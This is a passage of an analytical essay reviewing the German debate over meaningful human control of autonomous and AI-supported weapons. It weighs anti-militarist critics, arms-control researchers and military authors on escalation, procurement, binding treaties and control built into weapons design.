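Production figures are weaker evidence that human control is being lost than they seem, because they don't show how many drones are in the air at once for each available operator. Suppose an army uses 10,000 attack drones a month, or about 330 a day, and each needs half an hour of a pilot's attention. That makes roughly 167 hours of work a day, which 21 pilots could do in eight-hour shifts. But if the army launches all 10,000 within one hour to stop an invasion, it needs 5,000 pilots.

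Marischka's own article *Beispiel „Drohnenwall“*, from spring 2025, contains a counterexample. It cites a Ukrainian soldier who told the *New York Times* that the war becomes "strangely personal" when a drone chases you and somebody dozens of kilometres away is steering it. Drones can evidently kill in large numbers even when each has a pilot.

The companies' descriptions are better evidence for his case. Gundbert Scherf, co-founder of the Munich start-up Helsing, called the drone wall an "intelligent barrier" that would fight enemy forces and let friendly troops through, and that could replace minefields. Nobody approves the individual explosions in a minefield. Helsing also advertises that its HX-2 attack drone can operate in swarms and largely without human steering, although a drone that flies itself may still need someone to approve the target. Kreowski and Lye point to a 2019 position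 paper by the German army's development office, which describes a scenario in which up to 15,000 autonomous aircraft form swarms. But sales pitches and a planning scenario only show what some people want.

The obvious objection to Marischka is that a person still formally approves the attack in most known systems, which even other critics accept. In *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis* (2024), a paper for two German peace organisations that want a binding treaty, Çetin and Menninger write that many loitering munitions still need human approval, but that this requirement can be removed.

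The claim that control is "already lost" therefore goes too far as a general statement about single attacks. Marischka can defend a narrower claim, that control increasingly depends on a software setting which the manufacturer can change and parliaments cannot see. This is still worrying, because a safeguard that can disappear overnight is a poor basis for a treaty or for public trust. The critics' second answer is that the person who approves an attack may no longer be in a position to decide anything.

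### What is left of the person who approves

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who teaches in London, gives the fullest account of this view. In *Silicon Valley zieht in den Krieg* (2020), she names three things people need in order to act responsibly: freedom to act otherwise, enough knowledge to judge the consequences, and time to step in. She thinks AI erodes all three.

Soldiers work inside a network of screens and data feeds where the machine sets the speed and logic, and they come to function as one of its parts. Marischka describes one such system for the Bundeswehr, which combined a swarm of reconnaissance drones with software meant to identify the best-placed shooter for each target and instruct that soldier through a helmet display.

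Users rarely know which data the software was trained on, and with neural networks even the programmer cannot always explain a result. This makes it harder to meet the Delft ethicists' tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand the system properly. Schwarz points out that ship-defence guns with quite simple algorithms already react too fast for anyone to intervene. Automation bias weakens control further, because people who trust the machine suppress doubts, fill gaps with assumptions and stop looking for other evidence.

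Her main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car failed to classify her correctly, and its developers had built in a short delay before braking to limit false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to step in, but trusted the car so much that she was watching a video. The case shows how badly people supervise a machine that usually works. It is weaker evidence about officers who must confirm each target, because they at least have to look at it.

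Schwarz also fears a slower loss, which she calls moral atrophy. She argues that ethical judgement takes practice, including in situations with no good option, and that people who leave such decisions to software lose the skill. She takes this idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 described an electronic "conscience machine" that takes over responsibility while the human stands by and washes his hands. If she is right, keeping a human in the loop gradually becomes less useful even if the rules never change. She offers no measurements of this decline among soldiers, so it remains a plausible prediction.

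### Weber on machine speed and war as experiment

Jutta Weber, a sociologist of technology in Paderborn, asks why armies want such systems. Her essay in IMI's *Kriegsmatrix* (2025) borrows its title from three authors who count patriarchal structures and a martial idea of masculinity among the core elements of a "war matrix". Weber also finds this matrix in AI weapons, in the wish for superiority through speed and the readiness to accept errors that kill other people.

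Machine learning finds correlations and computes how likely something is without explaining it. Weber calls deciding over life and death on this basis "abstract violence". Suppose software is used to find militants by their contacts. The more often a suspect calls someone, the more suspicious that person becomes, even if he is only the suspect's godfather. Analysts who are afraid of missing anyone set broad criteria, and each new suspect adds further contacts.

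Weber's earlier article *Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt* (2024) gives an example from the American terrorist watch list, which holds about two million names. Tens of thousands of people complained about being on it, and 98 per cent of them had been confused with someone with a similar name. This shows how easily a wide search catches the wrong people, though 98 per cent is not the error rate of the whole list, since people with good reason to be on it seldom complain.

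Weber's most important argument is that a human in the loop cannot check the quality of AI-based warfare without giving up the speed for which the army bought it. A soldier can verify neither the training data nor the way the software keeps adjusting itself. The claim about speed is too strong as stated. If staff used to search for ten hours and then examine the target for ten minutes, and software cuts the search to one minute, they can keep their ten-minute examination and still finish in eleven minutes. But the human check then grows from under 2 per cent of the total time to about 90 per cent, so any commander who wants to go faster still will try to shorten it first. Weber's dilemma is better understood as a pressure to cut the human check, which grows as the rest of the process speeds up.

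Weber also calls this kind of warfare experimental. Helsing reportedly updates the software on its drones in Ukraine about once a week, which she considers trial and error with soldiers and civilians as guinea pigs. Armies may even welcome the confusion about who made a decision, because people can point to the machine's recommendation afterwards.

A saying in feminist peace research, "Security ruins safety," describes the wider problem. Weber takes it to mean that education, health care, work and less poverty protect people better than more weapons, and that the safety of civilians should come before national interests. She also sees a connection between European rearmament and conservative campaigns against gender equality, though she asserts it more than she demonstrates it. Her argument about speed does not depend on this connection.

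### Losing hold of escalation

Fear of an accidental war is older than the current debate. Computer professionals founded FIfF in 1984 partly because they feared that faulty early-warning software and short warning times could start a nuclear war by mistake. Karl Hans Bläsius, an AI researcher from Trier, has renewed this warning in a book that Marischka reviews very sympathetically in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (2026). Bläsius recalls several Cold War alarms in which systems delivered or misread false data and individuals prevented a catastrophe by using common sense. He fears a "flash war", a chain of autonomous attacks and counterattacks too fast for anyone to stop.

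Bläsius argues that an event whose probability always stays above zero is certain to happen eventually. That is true if the risk stays at or above some fixed level. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war reaches 50 per cent after 69 years and 63 per cent after a century. But if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, it would always stay above zero, yet the total chance of such a war would never exceed 2 per cent. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep reducing the risk, but it does not prove that disaster is inevitable.

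Marischka thinks that a flash war between cyber weapons came within reach in spring 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos proved able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. He acknowledges that defenders can use the same ability to fix those flaws. Bläsius leaves open whether today's systems could set off such a chain reaction, but expects this could change very soon.

In *Eskalierende KI, wachsender Widerstand*, Marischka (2026) also describes a slower form of escalation, which he calls "strategic loss of control", in which armies lose sight of the political aim and continue destruction for its own sake. He sees the duty to weigh each attack as a practical brake on war, apart from morality. Officers who have to consider what each target contributes may realise that more such attacks will achieve nothing, and generals have sometimes told their political leaders that no worthwhile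 targets remained. When staff can release hundreds of new targets by changing a few parameters, the military may never reach that conclusion.

This is perhaps his most original idea, because it explains what an army itself loses when it stops looking closely. He offers it as a suspicion about Gaza and Iran, and confirming it would require records from inside the headquarters. Armies also bombed without a clear purpose when people drew up every target list by hand, so AI has at most sped up an existing problem.

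### Losing a say in rearmament

The third loss concerns voters and their representatives. Germans argued for about a decade over whether the Bundeswehr should have armed drones. Scherf proposed his drone wall in March 2025. Within two weeks, while the parties were still negotiating a new government, the defence ministry announced that it would sign contracts for attack drones in the coming days. According to Marischka, the ministry decided this without parliament and kept the models and manufacturers secret. He concludes that it is unclear whether the Bundeswehr has already bought autonomous weapons.

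Marischka also expects the size and complexity of the new programmes to overwhelm the parliamentary committees. His later article *The New Spirit* (Marischka 2025) describes a procurement culture whose goal is to get new ideas to soldiers within 90 days and whose motto, taken from Mark Zuckerberg, is "Move fast and break things". He adds that private owners of infrastructure now influence wars directly, citing Elon Musk, who apparently decided where Ukraine could use his Starlink satellites.

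Parliament still has some role. By Marischka's own later account, the Bundestag approved a purchase of attack drones in February 2026. But a drone's software may change the week after members vote on it, and the vote alone does not give them control over such changes.

### "Human control" as a seal of approval

These critics argue that the demand for human control can help justify the weapons it was meant to restrain. Weber gives the example of the Israeli army, which publicly defended itself by stating that its targets were checked against international law and that there was always a human in the loop, since military lawyers reviewed the process. This defence made a technology that experts had discussed as dangerously hard to control look like an ethical instrument. Weber suspects that the lawyers often had very little time. The army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and called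 its systems mere tools for analysts. Weber replies that even a simple database needs someone to define what marks a person as an enemy.

She sees a precedent in the "war on terror", when talk of precision and surgical strikes made killing from a distance seem humane. *Targeted ? Killing* (2024), a joint statement by FIfF, IMI and a working group against armed drones, discusses a German case, the Bundeswehr research project GhostPlay. The project simulates decisions at "machine speed", and its head hopes that this will give soldiers more time for ethical and informed decisions. The three groups clearly doubt this and place GhostPlay in the same line of development as the Israeli targeting software. A faster search does free up time, but a commander can use that time either to think or to move on to the next target.

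The charge convincingly describes how armies can use the phrase, but it does not show that the standard is worthless. Article 36 itself ruled out mere button-pressing, and anyone who calls an approval a sham needs some idea of what a real one is. Marischka relies on such an idea when he insists that people should consider every target. Weber has not given up the term either, and since 2024 she has led a federally funded research network called "Meaningful Human Control".

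### Refusal instead of better interfaces

The critics want to stop the weapons or the practice, because clearer displays and better training would not reduce the pressure for speed. They disagree on how much to stop. The joint statement calls for outlawing AI-supported targeted killing as a war crime. An appeal by computer scientists, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), demanded that autonomous weapons be banned and that German drones not be armed. The most radical position is in a draft manifesto that Marischka quotes with approval, written for a conference against big technology companies in Berlin in April 2026. It rejects AI in principle and calls for resistance to make destructive software and hardware harmless.

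The critics themselves see obstacles to a ban. Bläsius considers arms control for AI hardly feasible, because anyone can copy software, encrypt it and send it abroad, and because it keeps changing as it learns. Kreowski and Lye saw no ban in sight because Russia, the United States and others opposed one. The joint statement proposes outlawing a practice, which would not require inspectors to read code in advance, but prosecutors would still have to prove afterwards that software had picked the victims.

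A country could also refuse on its own. By Marischka's reasoning about restraint, this would give its enemies an advantage, though he argues that it would be much smaller than the industry claims. American technology brought a quick victory in Iraq in 2003 but a strategic defeat later, and he expects numbers and recruits to decide the war in Ukraine despite the innovation. If he is right, a country would lose little by refusing. But he also reports that drones may account for up to 70 per cent of the dead and wounded in Ukraine, and a government that fears an attack is unlikely to trust his forecast enough to do without them.

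## The view that control is under pressure and needs binding rules

Arms-control researchers at the large German institutes would rather have rules that bind both sides than have one government give up AI weapons on its own, since that government would have to hope that its enemies gain little by keeping them. These researchers agree with the anti-militarists on most of the facts but interpret them more hopefully.

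### A restraint that may not last

The most recent assessment from proponents of this view is *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), the Friedensgutachten's chapter on military technology. People usually still decide on attacks, although armies could have handed these decisions to machines years ago. The chapter credits the international debate since 2014 for this.

They also see signs that this restraint could give way, either in a military emergency or because some states are willing to use fully autonomous weapons. Jamming adds to the pressure. To get around it, Ukrainian forces steer some drones by fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and flexibility, so manufacturers are working on drones that can attack certain targets, such as radar sites, with no link at all. The authors take the dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic as a sign that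 moral objections count for little against power interests.

Anti-militarists see the same gap between what armies could do and what they do, but expect it to close. They also doubt that a person's formal approval shows much restraint. In Gaza, according to Marischka, people apparently spent about 20 to 60 seconds checking a target that software had chosen. The institutes' reading allows politics more influence, because if debate has already held armies back without a treaty, a treaty might hold them back further.

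However, the authors infer the debate's effect from armies' restraint, which may have other causes. Officers may not trust the software, or may fear that it will hit their own troops. The Harpy was hunting radars long before the Geneva talks began. Its makers accepted autonomy early for a target that is easy to recognise, while armies mostly keep a person involved where targets are harder to tell apart. Technical caution explains this pattern at least as well as a moral norm does. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if armies still insisted on human involvement once the software had become reliable.

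Others see less restraint. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which urges states to open treaty negotiations, describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast. GIGA (2026), a Hamburg institute for global and area studies, reports that they are in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. These accounts contradict the Friedensgutachten less than they seem to, because the ICRC counts all autonomous weapons, including old ones like the Harpy, while the Friedensgutachten describes who usually decides. Autonomous attacks could be spreading fast and still make up a small share of all strikes. Determining that share would require a count of attacks with and without human approval.

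### AI already in service

In November 2025, PRIF (2025) announced a new edition of the *CNTR Monitor*, a yearly report on technology and arms control that it produces with the universities of Darmstadt and Gießen. Co-editor Malte Göttsche complained that gloomy visions of fully automated war often dominate discussions of AI. He and his colleagues wanted instead to examine technologies that are in use or about to arrive, such as software that finds and selects targets or helps plan missions. A summary by PEASEC, a research group in Darmstadt, lists three main themes: AI in military planning and state strategy, its misuse in biology and chemistry, and its use in checking compliance with arms-control agreements. Seven of the eleven people who wrote the Friedensgutachten chapter also wrote for this edition, so the two publications are not independent assessments.

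A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover existing software that proposes targets to an officer, so a rule would have to go further. The previous edition, the CNTR Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence, Semiconductors, and the Military* (2024), explains that even if a person makes the final decision, the software has already made countless "micro-decisions" that the operator cannot see while filtering and analysing the data. As armies try to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, human control increasingly looks like a bottleneck.

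On this point the Frankfurt researchers are close to Weber and Schwarz, but they differ on the remedy. Engineers are developing methods to make AI systems explain their results, but these methods generally make the systems slower and less capable, and armies want AI for its speed and performance. According to the CNTR Monitor, armies are therefore unlikely to adopt such methods unless the law requires it. Anti-militarists could see the same trade-off as a reason to do without the software altogether.

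Thomas Reinhold of PRIF, who contributed to both the Friedensgutachten and the 2025 Monitor, worries most about timing. In *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (March 2026), he asks what use an assessment is if armies field a technology before anyone has begun to assess it. In Ukraine, developers improvise weapons from commercial technology, send them to the front and improve them there in cycles lasting weeks. Technology assessment usually relies on long-term forecasts and discussions with the people affected, which take time and require a fairly clear idea of where the technology is heading.

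This is a serious problem for preventive arms control, since Altmann's four steps are meant for weapons that armies have not yet introduced. Reinhold wants analysts to examine a system's architecture, source code, hardware limits and data, and to keep tracking what it can do. He would involve more computer scientists and chip engineers, and admits he has no finished method. The analysts would need the source code, which manufacturers have little reason to share voluntarily.

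Reinhold sounds less confident about restraint in his article than in the chapter he co-wrote. He writes that armies are already using partly or fully autonomous systems in ways that blur the line between human judgement and machine execution, and that the debate on meaningful human control is falling behind. The two views are compatible if such uses are still rare, but in that case restraint is already weakening.

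### Why each state is tempted to loosen control first

The case for binding rules rests on a collective-action problem. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a person involved in every decision to attack. A higher number means a better outcome for that state. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects the argument.

| | B keeps control | B loosens control |
|---|---|---|
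| A keeps control | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A loosens control | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by loosening its own and 3 by keeping it. If B loosens control, A gets 2 by loosening it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by loosening control whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept control.

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a statement to a Bundestag subcommittee, Altmann (2019) argues that armies want autonomous weapons for fighting a roughly equal opponent, because a weapon that does not have to send information to a distant control station and wait for orders can attack sooner. They do not need such weapons for campaigns like the American drone strikes in the Middle East, where nobody threatens the remotely piloted aircraft. In his account,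 the first army to acquire them gains an advantage, but it shrinks once a rival follows, and both sides then face more weapons, shorter warning times and a greater risk of a war that neither wants.

Altmann contrasts military crises with stock exchanges, which introduced an emergency stop after trading programs had driven one another into sudden crashes. Nobody could order such a stop in a military crisis because there is no authority above states.

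This reasoning also has support outside peace research. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a study by Küsters for the European policy think tank cep, argues that Western reforms for meaningful human control are not strategically defensible on their own and that states need commitments others can verify. Küsters also thinks that time pressure, automation bias and a lack of transparency make human control an illusion. He agrees with much of the anti-militarists' analysis but prefers the solution the institutes propose.

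A treaty solves the problem only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a state that breaks the treaty loses 2 points if others find out. A state that loosens control alone can then expect 4 points minus twice the chance of exposure, which is less than the 3 points for keeping control if exposure is more likely than not. If nobody can detect a breach, the temptation to loosen control is as strong as without the treaty.

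The argument is hard to reconcile with the restraint that the Friedensgutachten describes. If loosening control first brought such a large advantage, armies would presumably have handed over the decision to attack years ago. Perhaps the military gain was small, or governments feared for their reputation. If loosening control while the other state kept it were worth only 2.5 instead of 4, each state would do best to keep control as long as the other did. States would then mainly need reassurance about one another, and even agreements without penalties might hold. But jamming raises that value again by making autonomy more useful. This could explain why restraint has lasted until now and why it may soon end. It also means that as autonomy becomes more valuable, states will have a greater need for binding rules but be less willing to sign them.

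### Altmann's case for a ban

Altmann criticises the Geneva talks for concentrating on whether machines could obey the law of war. He thinks it is at least as important to ask whether autonomous weapons would make war more likely. Even if autonomous weapons spared every civilian, they could lead one side to strike first in a crisis, for fear of losing its weapons before it can use them. Unmanned weapons in general also make it easier for democracies to use force abroad, because fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. He expected an arms race faster than the one in remotely piloted armed drones, which about 30 countries already had in 2019.

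Altmann therefore wants a legally binding international ban on autonomous weapons, which would amount to a duty of human control. He prefers the ICRC's definition, which covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions. If states banned all of these, people would have to perform those functions with every remaining weapon. He would expressly exempt close-range defence systems with an automatic mode, and he suggests securely recording remote-control data to check compliance.

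The German definition at the time was much narrower. In 2014, the defence ministry had defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that was meant primarily for lethal force against persons alone and could learn. In Geneva in 2018, the German delegation added "self-awareness" as a requirement. Altmann objected that weapons aimed at objects can also kill the people inside, and that AI would not become self-aware for a long time. Germany could have outlawed every weapon that met this definition and still kept the loitering munition from the earlier test case, because it attacks vehicles, does not learn and has no self-awareness.

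Altmann also found German policy contradictory. In 2018, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas asked the UN General Assembly to support "our initiative" for outlawing fully autonomous weapons, but Altmann could not tell which initiative Maas meant. By October 2019, 30 states were calling for a ban, but Germany was not one of them. Austria was the only EU member in the group.

If Altmann is right, a ban is both more urgent and harder to achieve. The greater the military advantage of these weapons, the more dangerous the arms race, but also the less willing the leading powers will be to give them up. He concedes that the United States and Russia would have to change their thinking considerably and put preventing war before preparing for it. The Friedensgutachten still called a legally binding ban "unrealistic" in spring 2026, before states in Geneva agreed on their text in September. The ban would also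 be strict, because it would forbid the loitering munition over open country, which most of the proposed tests of human control would allow.

### Dahlmann's demands

Anja Dahlmann of the IFSH wants rules on the human role in using autonomous weapons. In her 2023 statement to the Bundestag, she explained that regulation would set out which decisions people must make in which situations, and where machine support makes sense, rather than limit the range or number of drones, as older treaties might. Such rules keep someone answerable for each use of force and can also help to contain escalation. She added that she did not want to glorify the human role in war.

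She asked for several things from Germany:

- a national concept of human control that covers both the design of weapons and the rules for their use;
- a Bundeswehr strategy paper on which autonomous functions it wants, what it would use them for and what people would still do;
- a position from the Bundestag, preferably after a broad public debate that does not take ten years and that the defence ministry does not dominate, as happened with armed drones;
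- a red line for arms projects.

Other countries were further ahead. The United States had issued a directive in 2012, France had published a report by an ethics commission, and a committee of the British House of Lords was examining the subject. Dahlmann did not necessarily agree with these documents, but parliaments and the public could at least respond to them.

Germany's diplomats can hardly press others to accept a standard that their own government has not defined, so Germany has reason to start with itself even if only mutual rules hold. Weapons projects with German involvement already include autonomous functions, and manufacturers will decide what role humans play if the state does not. Still, a national red line can prepare for an international rule but not replace one, because it could put the Bundeswehr at a disadvantage. According to Table.Media's *AI in weapon systems* (2025),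 in November 2025 the defence ministry planned to publish a concept by the end of the year that would clarify how far weapons may operate without human control. This met part of Dahlmann's demand, though the ministry was again leading the work.

*The Debate on a Regulation of AWS* (Dahlmann 2024) outlines a possible international approach in which a binding treaty sets general rules and non-binding documents give the details. This would suit weapons that change within weeks. The treaty could require that a person understands the situation and can intervene, while experts regularly revise the guidance on what this means for a particular kind of drone.

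### Whether dual-use software defeats the case for rules

The most awkward problem for all these proposals, raised by the institutes' own researchers, is that dual-use software is hard to control. The Friedensgutachten concedes that export controls and classical arms control have only a limited effect on such software, which serves civilian and military purposes alike. GIGA goes further and calls traditional arms control obsolete for it. If this were true of every kind of rule, the collective-action argument would require something impossible.

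The difficulty mainly affects rules on who may own or sell the software. No treaty can keep a state from having image-recognition programs, but states can agree that a person must decide on each attack. The Friedensgutachten describes in the same chapter a precedent from biology for banning only the military use of a technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines prohibited agents by their purpose, so laboratories may work with dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine but not a weapon.

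The precedent also shows the limits of such a rule. For two decades, political differences kept the parties to that convention from even discussing how to verify compliance. A rule on AI weapons would be hard to verify too, since inspectors cannot see a drone's software settings. States can still write a binding rule when software is dual-use, but the rule's effect depends on the chance that violations will be exposed, and dual-use software lowers that chance.

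The CNTR Monitor identifies hardware as a possible starting point for regulation. The most powerful AI systems need specialised servers, few companies can make the chips, and governments can measure computing power. Controls on chips might therefore slow the development of large systems for military headquarters. They would do much less to limit small drones because, as the CNTR Monitor also notes, every modern smartphone has chips for image analysis, and armies can equip large numbers of cheap quadcopters with this capability.

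Altmann and Dahlmann nevertheless call for binding international rules. The Friedensgutachten chapter is more cautious. None of its eight opening recommendations concerns autonomous weapons or human control, and one asks Germany and Europe to expand their own AI capabilities. The chapter rejects a ban on dual-use research because nobody can draw a clear line between civilian and military uses. It considers technical standards, building legal requirements into weapons from the start, and "shared guardrails" more promising. One example of such guardrails is the action plan on military AI that 61 states supported in 2024, which includes human control but is only politically binding. The chapter leaves open whether such guardrails would last if some states ignored them and used fully autonomous weapons.

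## The view that control can be built into weapons and command

In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* ("three theses on the national regulation of autonomy in weapon systems"), Frank Sauer argues that Germany would lose little by binding itself to such guardrails, even if other states ignored them. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, published the essay in about 2022. Sauer teaches at a Bundeswehr university but has also written with Altmann and for the Böll report, so he has ties to both camps.

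### Sauer's three theses

Sauer wants the Bundeswehr to keep using autonomy, as it already does with Patriot. But he thinks people should still make life-and-death decisions as far as possible, someone should be legally responsible for every use of force, and armies should not speed everything up to machine pace.

His first thesis is that serious researchers and diplomats no longer argue about what an autonomous weapon is. In his view, the question is who or what does which task, when and where. He expects almost every weapon to be able one day to select and attack targets by itself at the push of a button, which would make a list of forbidden machines useless.

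The second thesis is that the form of the rules is clear. The government would require effective human control over all the Bundeswehr's weapons. It would give up any weapon whose design or use cannot guarantee such control, and any that targets people by their face, gait or body heat. Officers would then work out procedures for each setting. People must be able to foresee what the weapon will do and manage it at any time, and its effects must be traceable to them. Sauer stresses that this kind of control is different from remote control.

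According to the third thesis, such rules bring no military disadvantage. Autonomous weapons against people are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and it could use everything else against military targets as long as people kept control. A frigate on the high seas may fire automatically at incoming missiles, but infantry using a loitering munition in a town must select and attack the target themselves.

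Sauer overstates the agreement, because verdicts conflict on whether the radar-hunting munition is acceptable over open country. Even his own publications seem to differ. His essay would probably allow the munition, since it attacks a military target and planners can foresee its effects, but the Böll report does not.

Sauer's claim about military disadvantage is more important, because it contradicts the reasoning behind a treaty. If he is right, a state that keeps human control when others do not gives up only weapons it does not want or could not trust. He points out that image-recognition software could still mistake a turtle for a rifle, so infantry might prefer to choose targets themselves for their own safety. This was a good argument in 2022, but it gets weaker as the software improves. A munition that needs a person's approval is also useless in a town where the enemy has jammed the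 radio link, a disadvantage Sauer does not consider. His thesis is convincing for ships and air defence but doubtful for infantry.

Like Dahlmann, he wants Germany to write a national doctrine first and then promote it abroad. He thought it very unlikely that the Geneva talks would soon produce guidelines the major powers supported. States did agree on a text in September 2026, but somebody still has to work out what it means for a frigate or an infantry platoon.

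### Faster staffs under the same commander

The same foundation published a paper by two serving officers, an admiral and a major. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden* ("thoughts on the use of AI in military command and decision-making"), Bock and Schmarsow argue their case from the perspective of the Bundeswehr's staff college. Sensors already produce more data than a staff can read, and possible enemies use AI to decide faster. The officers believe that whoever makes the right decision first and acts on it wins.

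The officers go through a commander's work phase by phase. Software could assess the situation largely by itself, by detecting enemy weapons, identifying them and making a first evaluation. They see no legal or purely military reason for a person to supervise this, provided the commander thinks about the results. People would then recognise a need for action, check the options the software proposes, and make the final decision. The officers also want to keep a person there for tactical reasons, because an enemy could predict a process that always computes the textbook solution, and software cannot judge the morale of the troops.

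They base their confidence on Innere Führung ("inner leadership"), the Bundeswehr's doctrine of the soldier as a citizen in uniform, who remains bound by law and conscience and answers for his actions. AI does not relieve soldiers of this responsibility. Bock and Schmarsow add that society has to trust officers' integrity, since anyone who distrusts soldiers on principle will also reject their use of AI.

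But integrity does not help against a mistake that an officer cannot see. If the software has labelled a bus as a troop carrier, even a conscientious commander will base the decision on that error. Dahlmann and Dickow made this point about the filters that sort sensor data. A second difficulty is that the officers expect that one day only the flight time of the shell will separate the sighting of an enemy from the impact, yet they insist that a person must still "decide (be able to)". This could mean that a person has to make each decision or, if the words in brackets count, that a person might only need a right of veto. The officers' scenario leaves no time for either.

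A sharper reply comes from GIDS, the Hamburg institute linked to the same staff college. In *Wars without LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), Klaus (2022) complains that the public debate about "killer robots" hides other uses of military AI. He describes brigade staffs who, during large exercises, still marked the situation on maps with little flags and felt-tip pens and had to spot for themselves when several units had reported the same target. He says AI could help them work out what the enemy intends and calculate the time, aiming point, weapon and fuse setting that would do the least harm to civilians. He also discusses helmet displays, therapy for traumatised soldiers and brain-computer interfaces.

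So far this supports the two officers, but Klaus thinks the focus on killer robots also hides larger risks. Staff who leave the analysis to software lose practice, and then can't take over when it fails or notice when it is wrong. He concludes that AI-supported decisions about the use of weapons are more worrying than an AI weapon. Developers should therefore ensure from the start that people verify the individual steps, even if this makes the system perform less well.

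Bock and Schmarsow consider human supervision of the situation picture unnecessary, so the two military texts contradict each other on the most important point. Klaus has the better argument. Inner leadership can ensure that someone answers for a decision, but that person also needs a way to check the information behind the decision.

### Automatic defences as a precedent

A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 18 seconds. No crew can weigh up each shot in that time. Navies have used automatic defences for decades without anyone saying that crews had lost control of their ships. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at.

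In *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, a study of American policy, Hansen and Sauer (2019) explain that hardly anyone objects to such systems because most are stationary, repeat the same programmed actions, protect people and fire mainly at objects. Even the Böll report and Altmann's proposed ban exempt them.

The precedent therefore refutes the view that a person must approve every shot. It is much less relevant to attacks, because their targets, unlike incoming shells, may surrender or turn out to be ambulances. Hansen and Sauer also warn against a sharp division between old defensive systems and new offensive ones, because Patriot can shoot down aircraft with people on board. They look instead at how an army uses a weapon, and find that shooting down mortar shells raises fewer questions than an autonomous battle against tanks, aircraft and infantry.

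### Deciding before the launch

In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI* ("fit, or fitter, for war through AI"), Frank Werner (2026) wants to rely on advance decisions for attacks as well. Werner is a reserve officer and a researcher at GIDS, and he founded a humanitarian initiative to protect civilians in war.

He imagines that Russia has invaded the Baltic states. The Bundeswehr sends a largely unmanned force of aircraft and ground vehicles deep behind Russian lines, and a human commander travels with it as supervisor. If the commander is lost, someone else supervises from a distance. If that link fails too, the machines continue alone. They choose and attack targets inside a "kill box", a three-dimensional area that people defined beforehand. The machines have to obey the law of war.

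Armed forces already use kill boxes with artillery, torpedoes and guided missiles. Werner calls the human intention behind today's missiles specific. He calls the intention behind the machines he describes abstract, because these machines would search the box for any enemy forces. He argues that in both cases the software only carries out human instructions.

Florian Keisinger and Wolfgang Koch made a similar argument in April 2020 on FCAS Forum, the website of an expert panel for the planned Franco-German-Spanish air combat system. They consider responsibility more fundamental than whether someone is in the loop. They argue that people can also take part by deciding to use a system and by configuring it, and that rules people have set can justify automated decisions when humans would react too slowly.

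Peace researchers accept part of this argument, since Dahlmann and colleagues also give weight to limits set before launch. But the forecast problem is worse here than with the loitering munition. Werner's machines take over when the commander is gone and there is no radio contact, which is probably when events have moved furthest from the plan. His argument is therefore much less convincing for a long raid than for a short mission.

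Werner proposes replacing meaningful human control with "adaptive human control". People would approve or supervise attacks only where this makes operational sense, and only as long as it brings a significant advantage. He would allow fully autonomous attacks in closed areas at sea, in the air and in space, where he expects only combatants to be present in wartime. On land, he would allow them only once machines can follow the law of war better than people do.

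Part of this dispute rests on a misunderstanding of the term "meaningful human control". Article 36 introduced it two years before the 2015 open letter to which Werner traces it. Werner also takes it to forbid every weapon that operates without a person in or on the loop, but under the Delft ethicists' theory even a highly autonomous weapon can meet the standard. The real disagreement is about the purpose of control. Article 36 wanted people to judge attacks even when this is inconvenient. Werner's principle adds little to existing law, apart from the condition for land warfare, because any sensible commander already keeps control where it helps him to win.

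He also proposes that when nobody seems to be at fault for a suspected violation of the law, soldiers, commanders, manufacturers and developers should have to prove that they had not known of anything that might have contributed to it. This could work for damages claims, but in a criminal court it would conflict with the presumption of innocence.

### Ethics by design in a fighter programme

Airbus tried to apply such ideas in engineering. In a press release, *Future Combat Air System* (2020), it announced that it had set up an independent panel with Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute near Bonn, to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the air combat system, known as FCAS. Germany's defence and foreign ministries took part. A list of members on FCAS Forum includes Sauer, Dahlmann, Ulrich Kühn of the IFSH, and Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE.

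According to Defense Mirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies*, the panel wanted a responsible human operator to have full control "at all times and whatever the circumstances". This fits Keisinger and Koch's argument only if "full control" includes settings someone chose before take-off.

Airbus later hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the firm DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator for AI that explains its results. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, former fighter pilots were to help, and the project was meant to prepare for the system's certification and "ethical approval". In the slides *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS*, Grohs and Koch (2023) describe AI as too complex to understand fully and as vulnerable to deception, and they ask where meaningful human control is possible.

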